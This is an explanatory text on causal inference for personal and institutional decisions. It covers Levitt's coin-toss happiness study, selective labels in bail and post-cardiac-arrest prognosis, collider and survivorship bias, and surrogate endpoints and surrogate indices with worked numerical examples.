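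Self-control matters most for choices people repeat every day. Whether to break a bad habit was one of the more popular questions on Levitt's website, and more than 80% of the people who tossed a coin over it reported doing what the coin indicated. But when participants reported trying to break a habit, their friends and relatives judged that they had succeeded only 21% of the time after two months and 24% after six. A phone log would show most of these people continuing the habit, but treating that as proof that the habit served them well would mean overruling their own view of the habit.

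### Levitt's coin tosses

Levitt wanted to study undecided people, and the coin also let him test whether they would be happier if they made the change. He notes that forcing 500 of 1,000 married couples to divorce would measure the average effect across all kinds of couples, including contented ones for whom divorce could well be devastating. It would reveal little about couples who were already close to separating.

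The website opened in January 2013 and collected data for about a year, producing 22,511 usable tosses. Of these, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,686 about ending a relationship and 1,203 about going back to school. Others were about diets, tattoos and facial hair. Here, heads means making the change and tails means leaving things as they were. The site urged people who got heads to make the change within two months, and people who got tails to hold off for at least that long.

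Levitt surveyed participants two and six months later about what they had done and how happy they were. About 30% had named a friend or relative, who answered a separate survey. People outside the experiment rated how important each decision was, and Levitt used their ratings to divide the questions into two groups. Important decisions included quitting a job, breaking up, moving and having a child. His estimates of happiness leave out questions that visitors wrote themselves and choices between two new options, such as two colleges. The estimates use 10,094 responses at two months and 6,131 at six.

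After two months, about 63% of respondents had made the choice that matched their coin toss, compared with the 50% expected if the toss had no influence. Levitt suggests that many were so undecided that a small reason, such as pleasing the experimenter or contributing to science, was enough to persuade them to follow the coin. Some may also have expected to feel less regret if they left the decision to a coin.

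People who made a change were happier than those who didn't, but they were also younger, less educated and less likely to be married, and they had lower incomes. They probably differed in unrecorded ways too. The coin gets around this because it fell at random. It serves as an instrument, something that shifts the choice, has no connection with the person's circumstances and affects the outcome only through the choice. Levitt's estimator, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is a ratio:

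(average happiness after heads − average happiness after tails) ÷ (share who changed after heads − share who changed after tails)

Some people would change whatever the coin showed, and others would never change. On average, neither group's happiness should depend on the toss, so both cancel out of the top line. Any remaining difference comes from people whom the coin swayed, and the bottom line measures how many there are. This also assumes that nobody rebels against the coin by doing the opposite of what it shows.

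The table gives the results on a ten-point happiness scale, adjusted for characteristics such as age, income and happiness before the toss. Standard errors are in brackets. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors on either side of the estimate.

| Decisions | Survey | Extra share who changed after heads | Simple comparison of happiness | Coin-based estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
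| All | 2 months | 24.9 points | +0.449 | +0.041 (0.139) |
| All | 6 months | 21.1 points | +0.584 | +0.476 (0.214) |
| Important | 2 months | 11.1 points | +0.782 | +0.554 (0.495) |
| Important | 6 months | 11.2 points | +1.011 | +2.153 (0.652) |
| Less important | 2 months | 36.4 points | +0.213 | −0.073 (0.119) |
| Less important | 6 months | 29.5 points | +0.190 | −0.077 (0.194) |

Across all decisions, people who made a change were almost half a point happier at two months than people who did not. The coin-based estimate of the effect of changing is close to zero, and the difference between the two figures is too large to put down to chance. Most of the gap therefore seems to reflect who made changes rather than the effect of the changes.

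At six months, the coin-based estimate rises to 0.476, and all of the increase comes from the important decisions. Among people facing those decisions, average happiness was about 0.24 points higher after heads, or 24 points in total for every 100 people. Only about 11 of every 100 changed because of the coin, so those 11 must have gained a little over two points each on average. The interval around that estimate is about 0.9 to 3.4.

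Estimates for single decisions are even less precise. Quitting a job appears to raise happiness by 5.2 points after six months, but the interval is wide, from under 1 to nearly 10, because the coin changed only about 7 decisions in every 100. The estimate for ending a relationship is +2.7 points. Both results suggest that the change helped, but neither reliably shows how much.

Levitt (2016), the working-paper version of *Heads or Tails*, reported the same happiness estimates as the peer-reviewed article, which appeared online in 2020 and in print in 2021. The article adds other measures. One scored participants 1 if they felt at two months that they had decided correctly, 0 if they felt they had decided wrongly, and 0.5 otherwise. Changing because of the coin raised this score by 0.325 across all decisions, although happiness had hardly moved. The article describes the happiness scale as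 having seven points in some places and ten in others, but the average answer at six months was 7.06, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.

### Objections to the experiment

The volunteers were unusual. Most came through media connected with *Freakonomics*, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. They were also willing to consider letting a coin decide whether they left a partner. Levitt accepts that the coin would sway fewer people in the general population, but sees no clear reason why the benefits of changing would differ. He argues that if his volunteers had been people who put off obviously necessary changes, they should have been happier within two months, and they weren't. That reply is only partly convincing, since an overdue change could also take longer than two months to make people happier.

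Many participants did not answer the surveys. Among participants who named no friend or relative, 58% completed at least one survey. Levitt used the answers from friends and relatives to study the people who dropped out. For important decisions, people who had followed the coin were more likely to respond, by 5 percentage points at two months and 7 at six. He estimates that this difference accounts for a fifth of the coin's measured influence at two months and 25–30% at six. People who were happy after making a change were also especially likely to respond, which probably inflated the simple comparison by 10–20%.

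The coin-based estimate would be most biased if happy people responded more after heads and unhappy people responded more after tails. Levitt found this pattern among less important decisions but no sign of it among important ones. However, his six-month check on important decisions used only about 100 to 150 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate bias.

Participants might also have given untruthful answers. At two months, 61% said they had followed the coin on an important decision, while their friends and relatives put the figure at 57%. False claims of following the coin make its influence look larger than it was, which increases the ratio's denominator and makes the benefit of changing look too small. Friends and relatives also reported about the same happiness gap between changers and non-changers as the participants did. Levitt had too few answers from friends and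 relatives to usefully repeat the coin-based estimate with them.

The coin might also have affected mood directly. Someone who got heads and then stayed in a dull job might feel like a coward, while someone who got tails might feel relieved. Levitt assumes that this did not happen and does not test it directly in the article. The assumption matters because the ratio magnifies small errors. For important decisions at six months, if getting heads by itself raised mood by 0.1 points, the estimate would be about 0.9 points too high. A large effect of this kind is less likely because the follow-up surveys did not remind people how the coin had landed. A reaction to the toss would also probably fade with time, whereas the measured benefit was larger at six months than at two.

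### Whom the result describes

The estimates apply only to people undecided enough for a coin toss to sway them, not to someone who would have stayed in their job whatever the coin showed. They also average over people who may have fared quite differently. In Levitt's working paper, the estimate for important decisions at six months was +3.1 for participants with incomes above $50,000 and +0.6 for those with lower incomes. Higher earners may have savings that make a change easier to live with, but the estimates are so imprecise that chance could explain the difference.

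Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing decisions. He reasons that, in standard economic theory, people on the margin should be equally well off either way, so a large gain from changing suggests a bias towards the status quo. But the large gain is also consistent with the Roy model, in which a person on the margin expects the benefits of changing to equal the drawbacks. A happiness score at six months leaves out many of the drawbacks, such as the dread beforehand, the painful conversations and the unsettled first weeks. If these were bad enough, hesitating was reasonable even for people who ended up two points happier.

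Levitt went further in a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), saying the data suggest that "we would all be better off if we did more quitting". His experiment cannot support a claim about everyone, because people who are content in their jobs and marriages had little reason to visit the website. They might be worse off if they quit, like the office workers who would have lost £1,100 a month as electricians.

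## Outcomes that were never recorded

Every decision record lacks the counterfactuals, and many also lack outcomes that did happen. If a woman moves to another city and ignores the survey a year later, her row shows her circumstances and her choice, but not whether she is satisfied. Assigning people's choices by lottery can make up for the missing counterfactuals on average, but even with a perfect lottery, outcomes that are missing for only some people can bias the comparison.

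Suppose a lottery sends 500 of 1,000 people to a new city. Moving has no effect on satisfaction, and 60% of each group are satisfied a year later. Of the stayers, 80% answer the follow-up survey whether or not they are satisfied, so 240 of their 400 replies (60%) come from satisfied people. Of the movers, 90% of the satisfied people reply but only half of the dissatisfied, some of whom have already left the city. That produces 270 satisfied replies and 100 dissatisfied ones, or 73% satisfied. Judging by the replies alone, moving would appear to raise satisfaction by 13 percentage points.

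For each group, the error is

average among those recorded − average among all = share missing × (average among those recorded − average among those missing)

Of the 500 movers, 130 (26%) did not reply, and only 23% of those 130 were satisfied. The error is therefore 0.26 × (73 − 23) = 13 points. It would be zero if people who replied and people who didn't were equally satisfied. Analysts often make a similar assumption, called missing at random. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) defines it to mean that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is visible gives no further information about what it is. Like the assumption of no unmeasured confounding, it concerns values that nobody recorded, so the record can't be used to confirm it.

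### Selective labels in bail decisions

In other records, the decision determines whether an outcome is recorded at all. A judge who sets bail has to predict whether a defendant will come back to court if released, and the court finds out only if she releases him. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues describe this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). Labels are the known outcomes a model learns from, and they are selective when they exist only for cases that received a particular decision. What a jailed defendant would have done if released is a counterfactual, and it appears in these records as a missing outcome. Lenders face the same problem with the applicants they reject, and employers with the candidates they don't hire.

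Judges, like doctors, act on information that is never recorded. Suppose a judge releases young defendants only when a relative comes to court to vouch for them, and most of those she releases return for trial. If the records omit the relative's appearance, a model trained on her cases would rate all young defendants as safe to release. As with the asthma rule, testing the model on more of the people she released would not expose the mistake. Releasing defendants at random would expose it, but few courts would agree to that. D'Amour (2025) argues more generally in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that high stakes make careful evaluation both essential and harder.

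Some conclusions hold even when nothing is known about why outcomes are missing. Liu and colleagues consider algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how similar the two groups' rates of each decision are. They can sometimes show from the record that an algorithm already in use isn't the best available compromise between accuracy and fairness, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. They can then construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair.

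### Lenient and strict judges

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and courts often assign cases to them more or less at random, so one judge might jail a defendant whom another would have released. Lakkaraju and colleagues used these differences in a method called contraction to compare a model with human judges without guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved.

In an invented example, two judges each have 100 randomly allocated defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to return to court. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 13 fail to return. An analyst uses a model to rank the lenient judge's 90 released defendants by risk, then removes the 20 with the highest predicted risk, leaving 70, the same number as the strict judge released. If only 8 of these 70 failed to return, this selection is better than the strict judge's. The comparison is fair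 because random allocation makes the two sets of 100 alike. However, the lenient judge's own ten jailings stay in place, so the better result comes from the lenient judge and the model combined. The method also cannot test a rule that would release more than 90.

Lakkaraju and colleagues tried contraction on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) then studied bail in detail, using the allocation of cases to judges among other strategies. One of its simulations suggested that choosing whom to jail by predicted risk could cut crime by up to about a quarter with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to about two fifths with no increase in crime. No court had tried either policy. A judge may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as how violent a crime would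 be.

In studies of this kind, the judge serves as an instrument, as the coin did in Levitt's experiment. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a manual for economists, covers such designs in general. They require that courts assign cases at random or nearly so, and that judges not affect the outcome except through their release decisions. A judge who sent more reminders about court dates, for example, would break the second requirement. When a court has dozens of judges with few cases each, release rates measure each judge's leniency imprecisely, which can bias the usual estimates. The manual recommends an estimator that leaves out a defendant's own case when it measures the leniency of that defendant's judge.

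Analysts may also want to know how many defendants would fail to return if judges released everyone. If one judge did release everyone, they could count this in her records. The lenient judge comes close, since she jailed only ten of her 100 defendants. If she had released them all, at least 18 of the 100 would have failed to return, and at most 28, if all ten she jailed had failed to. The strict judge's cases alone give a range of 13 to 43. Since both caseloads represent the same population, the lenient judge's narrower range applies to all defendants.

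Estimating a single failure rate requires more assumptions. Releasing 20 more people produced 5 more failures. That 25% is the failure rate among defendants whom only the lenient judge would release, provided that the strict judge never releases anyone the lenient judge would jail. Economists call this condition monotonicity. Two judges would violate it if one were stricter than the other on drug charges but more lenient on theft. *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) cites an argument that the standard version of monotonicity implies that all judges are equally skilled. The paper considers a looser version, which allows judges with different observed characteristics to disagree in both directions.

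Even with monotonicity, 25% need not be the rate for all defendants. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, show that this requires an extra assumption, that the hidden traits that make people likely to fail are unrelated to how much their chance of release depends on which judge they get. They consider this assumption too strong. Competent judges would violate it, because they would all release the obviously safe and jail the obviously dangerous, so the choice of judge would matter mainly for people in between. Without the assumption, the data generally give only a range for that rate.

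Differences between judges don't help where all the judges agree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, the records can't show what happens when such defendants are released, even if the file includes everything the judges saw. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling such gaps with the outcome that the experts' agreement implies. This is sensible if they agree because they know how such cases would turn out, but if they share a mistake, the method copies it into the training data.

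### How a poor prognosis confirms itself

Suppose doctors treating 100 patients with a poor prognosis withdraw life support from 80 of them, who die. Five of the other 20 recover, so the recorded recovery rate is 5%. If the doctors had continued life support for everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 5% (if none of the 80 recovered) to 85% (if all of them did).

Among the 20 who stayed on life support, the rate was 25%. It would apply to all 100 only if the decision to continue were unrelated to a patient's prospects. The doctors probably continued life support for patients with better prospects, so the rate for all 100 would probably have been lower, but the record doesn't show by how much.

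Now suppose that 25% of all such patients would recover if treatment continued, and that the doctors had continued it only where families insisted, regardless of prospects. Their successors read that 5% of such patients recover, and withdraw life support from 90 of the next 100. Two or three of the remaining ten recover, and the recorded rate falls to between 2% and 3%, although the patients' prospects haven't changed. If doctors eventually withdraw support from everyone, the recorded rate will be zero, as it would be if recovery were impossible. The doctors' low expectations led to the deaths that appear to justify them, and once nobody continues treatment, no new case can contradict them. A model trained on this record could reinforce the pattern if doctors acted on its forecasts.

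### Expert guesses about recovery after cardiac arrest

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tries to fill this kind of gap with expert opinion. The study covers 2,497 adults admitted to one American medical centre between January 2010 and July 2022 after resuscitation from cardiac arrest. The researchers considered the outcome clear for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive and 342 did not recover. The other 1,429 died without anyone learning whether their brains would have recovered, 867 after doctors withdrew life support and 562 after organ failure or another cardiac arrest.

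The recovery rate was 68% among patients with clear outcomes. Across the whole group, it could be anywhere from 29% to 86%, depending on how the 1,429 patients without clear outcomes would have fared. Earlier modellers often counted all of these patients as not recovering. Shen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way largely learns to predict when doctors give up, rather than which patients could recover.

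In an earlier clinical study, three to five experts independently read an anonymised summary of each of the 1,429 cases and judged how likely the patient would have been to wake and leave hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven answers, ranging from no chance to more likely than not, and most of their answers were "no chance" or a chance of at most 1%. Shen and colleagues converted the answers to numbers, usually the top of each range, and averaged them for each patient.

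They then trained models to predict recovery from facts available early on, such as age, heart rhythm and response to pain. One neural network learned only from the clear outcomes. Others were also penalized for departing from the experts' averages, and gave extra weight to known non-recoveries. The table shows how three of the networks performed on patients outside their training data.

| Training | Ranking score, clear outcomes | Forecast error, clear outcomes | Average distance from experts, unclear outcomes |
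|---|---|---|---|
| Clear outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate pull towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong pull towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The ranking score, which Caruana and colleagues also used for pneumonia, barely differs between the networks. Forecast error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the result, counting recovery as 1 and non-recovery as 0. Answering "50%" for every patient would score 0.25, and the third network did worse than that on patients whose outcomes are known. The first network's forecasts for those patients were good, but it gave patients with unclear outcomes much higher chances of recovery than the experts did. Most patients in its training data had recovered, whereas those with unclear outcomes were much sicker. Two thirds of them were in a coma without some brainstem reflexes, compared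 with 9% of those who recovered.

The first network may well have been too optimistic, but the last column can't establish that, because it measures agreement with the experts rather than accuracy. The experts belong to the profession whose pessimism is in question, and if they share an unfounded belief, the network closest to them reproduces it. Shen and colleagues say that the guesses may be wrong and that the results may reflect one hospital's habits. They present the method as a way to show the trade-off between the two groups of patients, and don't claim to have found the true chances of recovery.

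### Survivorship, dropout and collider bias

Survivorship bias arises when a record includes only the people who did not drop out. Suppose that 100 people retrain as electricians. Three years later, 60 are still in the trade and earn an average of £3,600 a month, while the 40 who left earn an average of £2,500. A survey of those still working as electricians would give an average of £3,600, but the average for all 100 is £3,160.

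Dropout occurs when people enter the record and later leave it, as many of Levitt's coin-tossers did when they stopped answering. Someone wearing a camera for a life log might take it off during the worst weeks of a divorce. Dropout is easier to examine than survivorship because the analyst can count the people who left and compare their earlier circumstances with those of the people who stayed.

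Collider bias arises when an analyst looks only at cases selected by something that both the choice and the outcome affect. This common effect is called a collider. In an invented town, for example, running has no effect on knee pain, but both influence who visits the sports clinic, so visiting the clinic is a collider.

| People | In the town | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Runners with knee pain | 100 | 80 |
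| Runners without knee pain | 400 | 200 |
| Non-runners with knee pain | 100 | 60 |
| Non-runners without knee pain | 400 | 20 |

In the town, 20% of runners and 20% of non-runners have knee pain. At the clinic, 29% of runners and 75% of non-runners do, so running appears to protect the knees. Runners often come for a routine check-up, while non-runners seldom come unless something hurts. If only running affected attendance, runners would be overrepresented at the clinic, but the rate of pain in each group would match the town's. If only pain affected attendance, the clinic's rates would be too high but still equal.

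An analyst can introduce the same bias into a complete record by comparing townspeople who made the same number of clinic visits, even though this looks like a careful adjustment for circumstances. Clinic visits don't belong in X because they come after the decision to run and partly result from it.

### When a blank is informative

Missing cases do much less harm if an analyst knows how they go missing. In the lottery example, 90% of satisfied movers and 50% of dissatisfied ones replied. Dividing each count of replies by its reply rate gives 270 ÷ 0.9 = 300 satisfied movers and 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200 dissatisfied ones, which restores the true figure of 60% satisfied. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting.

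Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, analyses a theoretical model in which each person chooses once, using a private clue about which option is best and a view of some earlier choices. Some choices are more likely to be visible than others, as when a shopping site displays purchases more often than decisions not to buy. If the site shows every purchase and no refusals, an earlier visitor whose choice isn't shown must have refused. If it shows 80% of purchases and 20% of refusals, and the two were equally likely to begin with, there is an 80% chance that a choice that isn't shown was a refusal.

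Zhao proves that people's choices eventually become as good as full information would allow, under three main conditions. People must know the display rule, they must be able to detect enough recent choices from displays or blanks, and their private clues must sometimes be strong enough to correct a mistaken belief. They don't need names if the same rule applies to everyone. For example, if a site displays half of all purchases and shows 300 from 1,000 visitors, people can estimate that about 600 visitors bought and 400 did not, even if the site never shows refusals.

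This success depends heavily on knowing the rule, and Zhao also shows that learning can fail when people are only very slightly wrong about it. If visitors believe that the site shows every purchase when it omits a few, they treat each omitted purchase as a certain refusal. Some then make the wrong choice, however many people have gone before them. Zhao doesn't claim that every small error is so damaging, and one would matter less in the lottery survey. An analyst who thought that 60% of dissatisfied movers had replied, when only 50% had, would estimate that 64% of movers were satisfied rather than 60%.

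Zhao's visitors are trying to recover choices, whereas a decision record usually shows the choice and lacks the outcome. If a bail file has no outcome, we can infer that the judge thought the defendant was a risk, but not how he would have behaved if released. Survey researchers can estimate reply rates by picking some non-responders at random and working hard to reach them, but they can't follow up on a release that never happened.

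## Outcomes that come late or are spread thin

Someone who moves to another city for work at 30 may not know until retirement how the move affected their savings. By then the move will also have slightly changed their friendships, their health and perhaps their parents' old age. A researcher who waited long enough could record all of these outcomes, but many other things will also have shaped them by then, and the move's effect on each may be too small to detect.

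### Between the choice and the outcome

Illnesses, recessions and inheritances make people's savings diverge over the years. If a lottery decided who moved, these events would not favour either group on average, but they would add noise. If each year adds an independent random shock of the same typical size, the spread of the total grows with the square root of the number of years, so it is five times as wide after 25 years as after one. Detecting an effect of a fixed size then takes 25 times as many people.

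People also keep making choices after the lottery. Suppose that ten years later, 20% of the movers have gone back and 40% of the stayers have moved. If satisfaction depends only on where people live now, the difference in average satisfaction between the groups is 80% − 40% = 40% of the effect of living in the new city. Leaving out everyone who switched would not fix this, because people often go back when a move turns out badly. Researchers may also lose touch with participants. If they lose 3% of those remaining each year, only 47% are left after 25 years.

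Researchers therefore often rely on a surrogate, an early measurement used in place of the later outcome. *Surrogate endpoints* (Ellenberg, 1993) gives blood pressure as a well-accepted example. Lowering it brings a patient no immediate benefit, but trials had amply shown that doing so reduces heart attacks and strokes, so makers of a new blood-pressure drug only had to show that the drug lowered blood pressure.

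### Prentice's criterion

A surrogate has to do more than go along with the outcome. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, defined it as a measurement for which a valid test of "the treatment makes no difference to this" is also a valid test of "the treatment makes no difference to the true outcome". He turned this into a condition that researchers can check if they have data on all three variables. With S for the surrogate, it amounts to

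Y is independent of A, given S

Among people with the same surrogate value, those who received the treatment and those who did not must have the same distribution of outcomes. For events such as death, Prentice's own version requires the event rate at every moment to be unrelated to the treatment, given the surrogate's history up to then. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

His example of breast cancer screening shows how demanding this is. Researchers wanted to use diagnoses of "advanced" cancer as a surrogate for deaths. The definition of "advanced" has to be broad enough that cancers outside it carry almost no risk of death, but strict enough that women with advanced cancer face the same risk whether or not they attended screening. Broadening the definition makes the second requirement harder to meet.

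Whether a measurement is a good surrogate also depends on which options are being compared. Smoking histories might work for comparing educational programmes against lung cancer, but they would be useless for judging a drug meant to prevent the cancer without reducing smoking. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about using surrogates at all. He cited a large trial in which the treated group had better blood pressure, smoking habits and cholesterol than the control group, but not the expected reduction in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that such improvements may take a long time to reduce deaths and may never fully undo earlier damage.

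### The surrogate index

One measurement rarely captures all the effects of a choice, so Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine many early measurements into a forecast of the late outcome. Their method uses two samples. The first is an experiment that records the choice and the early measurements but ends before the late outcome. The second is an older dataset that has the early measurements and the late outcome but need not include the choice.

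The analyst uses the older record to estimate the surrogate index, E[Y | S, X], which is the average late outcome Y for people with given early measurements S and circumstances X. The analyst then calculates the index for everyone in the experiment and compares the average forecast in the two groups. In a simple linear model, if a programme raises reading scores by 4 points and each point goes with £50 more in later yearly earnings, the forecast effect is £200 a year.

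The method needs three assumptions:

- The experiment has no unmeasured confounding, which random assignment ensures.
- The early measurements together satisfy Prentice's criterion.
- People with the same early measurements and circumstances have the same distribution of late outcomes in both samples. Athey and colleagues call this comparability.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on GAIN, a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside had assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers followed them for nine years. Averaged over the 36 quarters, the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. Athey and colleagues hid the late outcomes in Riverside and tried to forecast this effect from the early ones, using records of 13,725 people in three other places.

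| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far, in points | Surrogate-index forecast, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The programme's effect was large at first and then faded. Extending the result of the first six quarters would have given an estimate almost twice the true effect, while the surrogate index's estimate was within 0.3 points of it.

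The test was a little easier than it looks, because the first six quarters are part of the nine-year average. They contribute 11.7 × 6 ÷ 36, or about 2 of the 6.4 points, so the method had to forecast only the other 4.4. A researcher working in real time also wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough. After three quarters, the forecast was 4.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4 to 5.0, which excludes the measured effect.

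With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also check the assumptions. After accounting for six quarters of early data, they found no sign that the programme was further linked to later employment, which is consistent with Prentice's criterion. But the comparability assumption failed, because later employment was about 1.1 points lower in Riverside than among people elsewhere with the same early record. The forecast was still accurate, perhaps because a shortfall shared by everyone in Riverside cancels out when the programme and control groups are compared.

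Most of the estimate's precision comes from the assumptions. Without Prentice's criterion, the same six quarters of data only narrow the effect on employment to between −18.6 and +12.4 points. Without comparability, the range is −7.6 to +19.4.

### When the surrogate improves and the patient dies

In the 1980s, doctors often gave drugs to suppress extra heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. Extra beats contract the heart before it has filled, and *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that they can turn into fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that stops the heart from pumping. Patients with more extra beats were more likely to die, so having fewer of them seemed a sensible surrogate for survival.

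The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. It took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. Journal Watch reported that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review, reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by about 2.5 (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and the risk of death from a disturbed heart rhythm by 3.6. The review adds that doctors have since applied the finding too freely to patients with other heart conditions, whom CAST did not study.

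*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses these drugs to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment does harm even though it improves the surrogate and better surrogate values go with better outcomes. In CAST, the drugs must have affected survival by some route other than the extra beats, which Prentice's criterion rules out. A surrogate index built from records of untreated patients would have predicted fewer deaths among patients taking the drugs.

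The same can happen with everyday choices. Suppose that in a survey, satisfaction is 0.1 points higher for every extra £100 of monthly income, but only 0.04 of those points come from the money. The rest comes from good health, which helps people both earn more and enjoy life. A promotion that pays £500 more a month would appear to add 0.5 points, but the money would add only 0.2. If the longer hours take away 0.6, the promotion lowers satisfaction by 0.4.

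Cancer researchers now try to catch such failures by testing separately whether patients with a better surrogate live longer and whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also lengthen life more. The second test requires multiple trials that measured both the surrogate and survival. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* lists successes, such as survival without a relapse as a surrogate for overall survival after treatment for early colon cancer. But tumour shrinkage and time without progression failed as surrogates for survival in most of the advanced solid tumours assessed.

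### Hidden traits that persist

A surrogate can fail even if a choice affects the final outcome only through it. Suppose that job training affects later employment only by getting people into work sooner, and that energetic people are more likely both to find work early and to be working years later. If a trained and an untrained person both have jobs after six quarters, the untrained person found work without the training, so she is probably more energetic and more likely to be working years later. Training and later employment are therefore related even among people with the same surrogate value, which violates Prentice's criterion. Early employment is a collider because both training and energy affect it.

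*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that surrogate methods overestimate long-term effects if they ignore such traits. In the example, the forecast attributes all the later success associated with early work to that work, including the part that comes from energy. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) also aims to correct this problem.

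*Long-term Causal Inference Under Persistent Confounding via Data Combination* (Imbens, Kallus and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to correct for unrecorded traits by using the order of the early outcomes. The method combines a short experiment with a longer record that includes the late outcome, but where unrecorded traits affect both the choice and the outcomes. It divides the early outcomes into three successive groups, such as employment in the first, second and third years.

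The main assumption is that first-year employment affects employment in the third year and beyond only through the second year. If first-year and third-year employment are still related among people with the same choice, circumstances and second-year employment, a hidden trait must be responsible. Employment in the first and third years can then serve as two indirect measurements of that trait. The method also requires that both measurements depend strongly enough on the trait, and that the people in the experiment have the same mix of hidden traits as those in the longer record.

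Imbens and colleagues tried this on job-training data to which they had added artificial confounding, and their estimates had smaller errors than methods that ignored it. The test shows that the correction works on the kind of confounding they added, but real data may not follow the same pattern. For example, if a colleague from someone's first-year job offers them work in the fourth year, the method would attribute the first job's lasting effect to a hidden trait.

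### Forecasts checked against longer experiments

Most of the recent tests of surrogates come from online companies, which run thousands of randomised experiments and can let a few of them continue. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared early forecasts from a surrogate index with results after two months at Netflix. The two agreed on statistical significance about 95% of the time, but forecasting "no significant effect" every time would have been right about 79% of the time. Of the changes that would have been approved using the index, 79% had a significant benefit at two months. These made up 65% of all the changes with a significant benefit at two months.

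*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) had a longer horizon. With more than a month of data, its surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on 18 months of revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably improve on existing practice.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) pooled the experience of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought that effects seldom change direction between the short and long run, but the paper documents exceptions. Facebook turned off several measures of content quality for a random group of users. These users were more active by most metrics after a month, but less active after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, people watched 0.5% less after three weeks, but watching had recovered by three months and rose relative to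 a comparison group.

The experts preferred to learn surrogates from past experiments because ordinary records are confounded. For example, people with more free time are more active both now and later. In a 21-month experiment on advertising at Pandora, an internet radio service, estimates from observational methods were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that surrogate indices tend to produce narrow confidence intervals, which reflect random error but not confounding. Trying to raise a surrogate can also make it a worse predictor of the outcome. Suppose users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. A company could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would have no reason to expect day-60 activity to rise as well.

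The evidence that reversals are rare is limited, because companies usually stop an experiment early if it is going badly and so seldom learn how it would have ended. This is another case of the selective labels problem. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that there is no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) points out that in experiments, the treatment often continues and keeps affecting people after the early measurements end. Many life choices present the same difficulty. If someone moves to a new city and still lives there in year ten, data from their first year can't capture how living there affects them in the ninth, unless the later effect follows predictably from the early one.

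### How many people a small effect takes

Some choices have effects spread over many parts of life, so each part changes only slightly. To compare effects measured on different scales, statisticians divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome varies between people. If satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, an effect of 0.1 points is 0.05 standard deviations.

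Suppose a study should have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is none. With two equal groups, it needs approximately

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d² ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

| Effect in standard deviations | Effect on satisfaction, in points | People per group |
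|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1,570 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 157,000 |

Population registers are large enough for the last row, but the choices they record are not random. Suppose that 60% of movers and 40% of stayers have a close family, which the register doesn't record, and that a close family raises satisfaction by half a standard deviation. This alone would bias the estimate by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations. With 157,000 people per group and a true effect of 0.01, the estimate would be about 0.11. With 6,300 per group and a harmful effect of −0.05, the expected estimate would be a benefit of 0.05. This bias would stay below 0.01 only if the shares with a close family differed by less than two percentage points.

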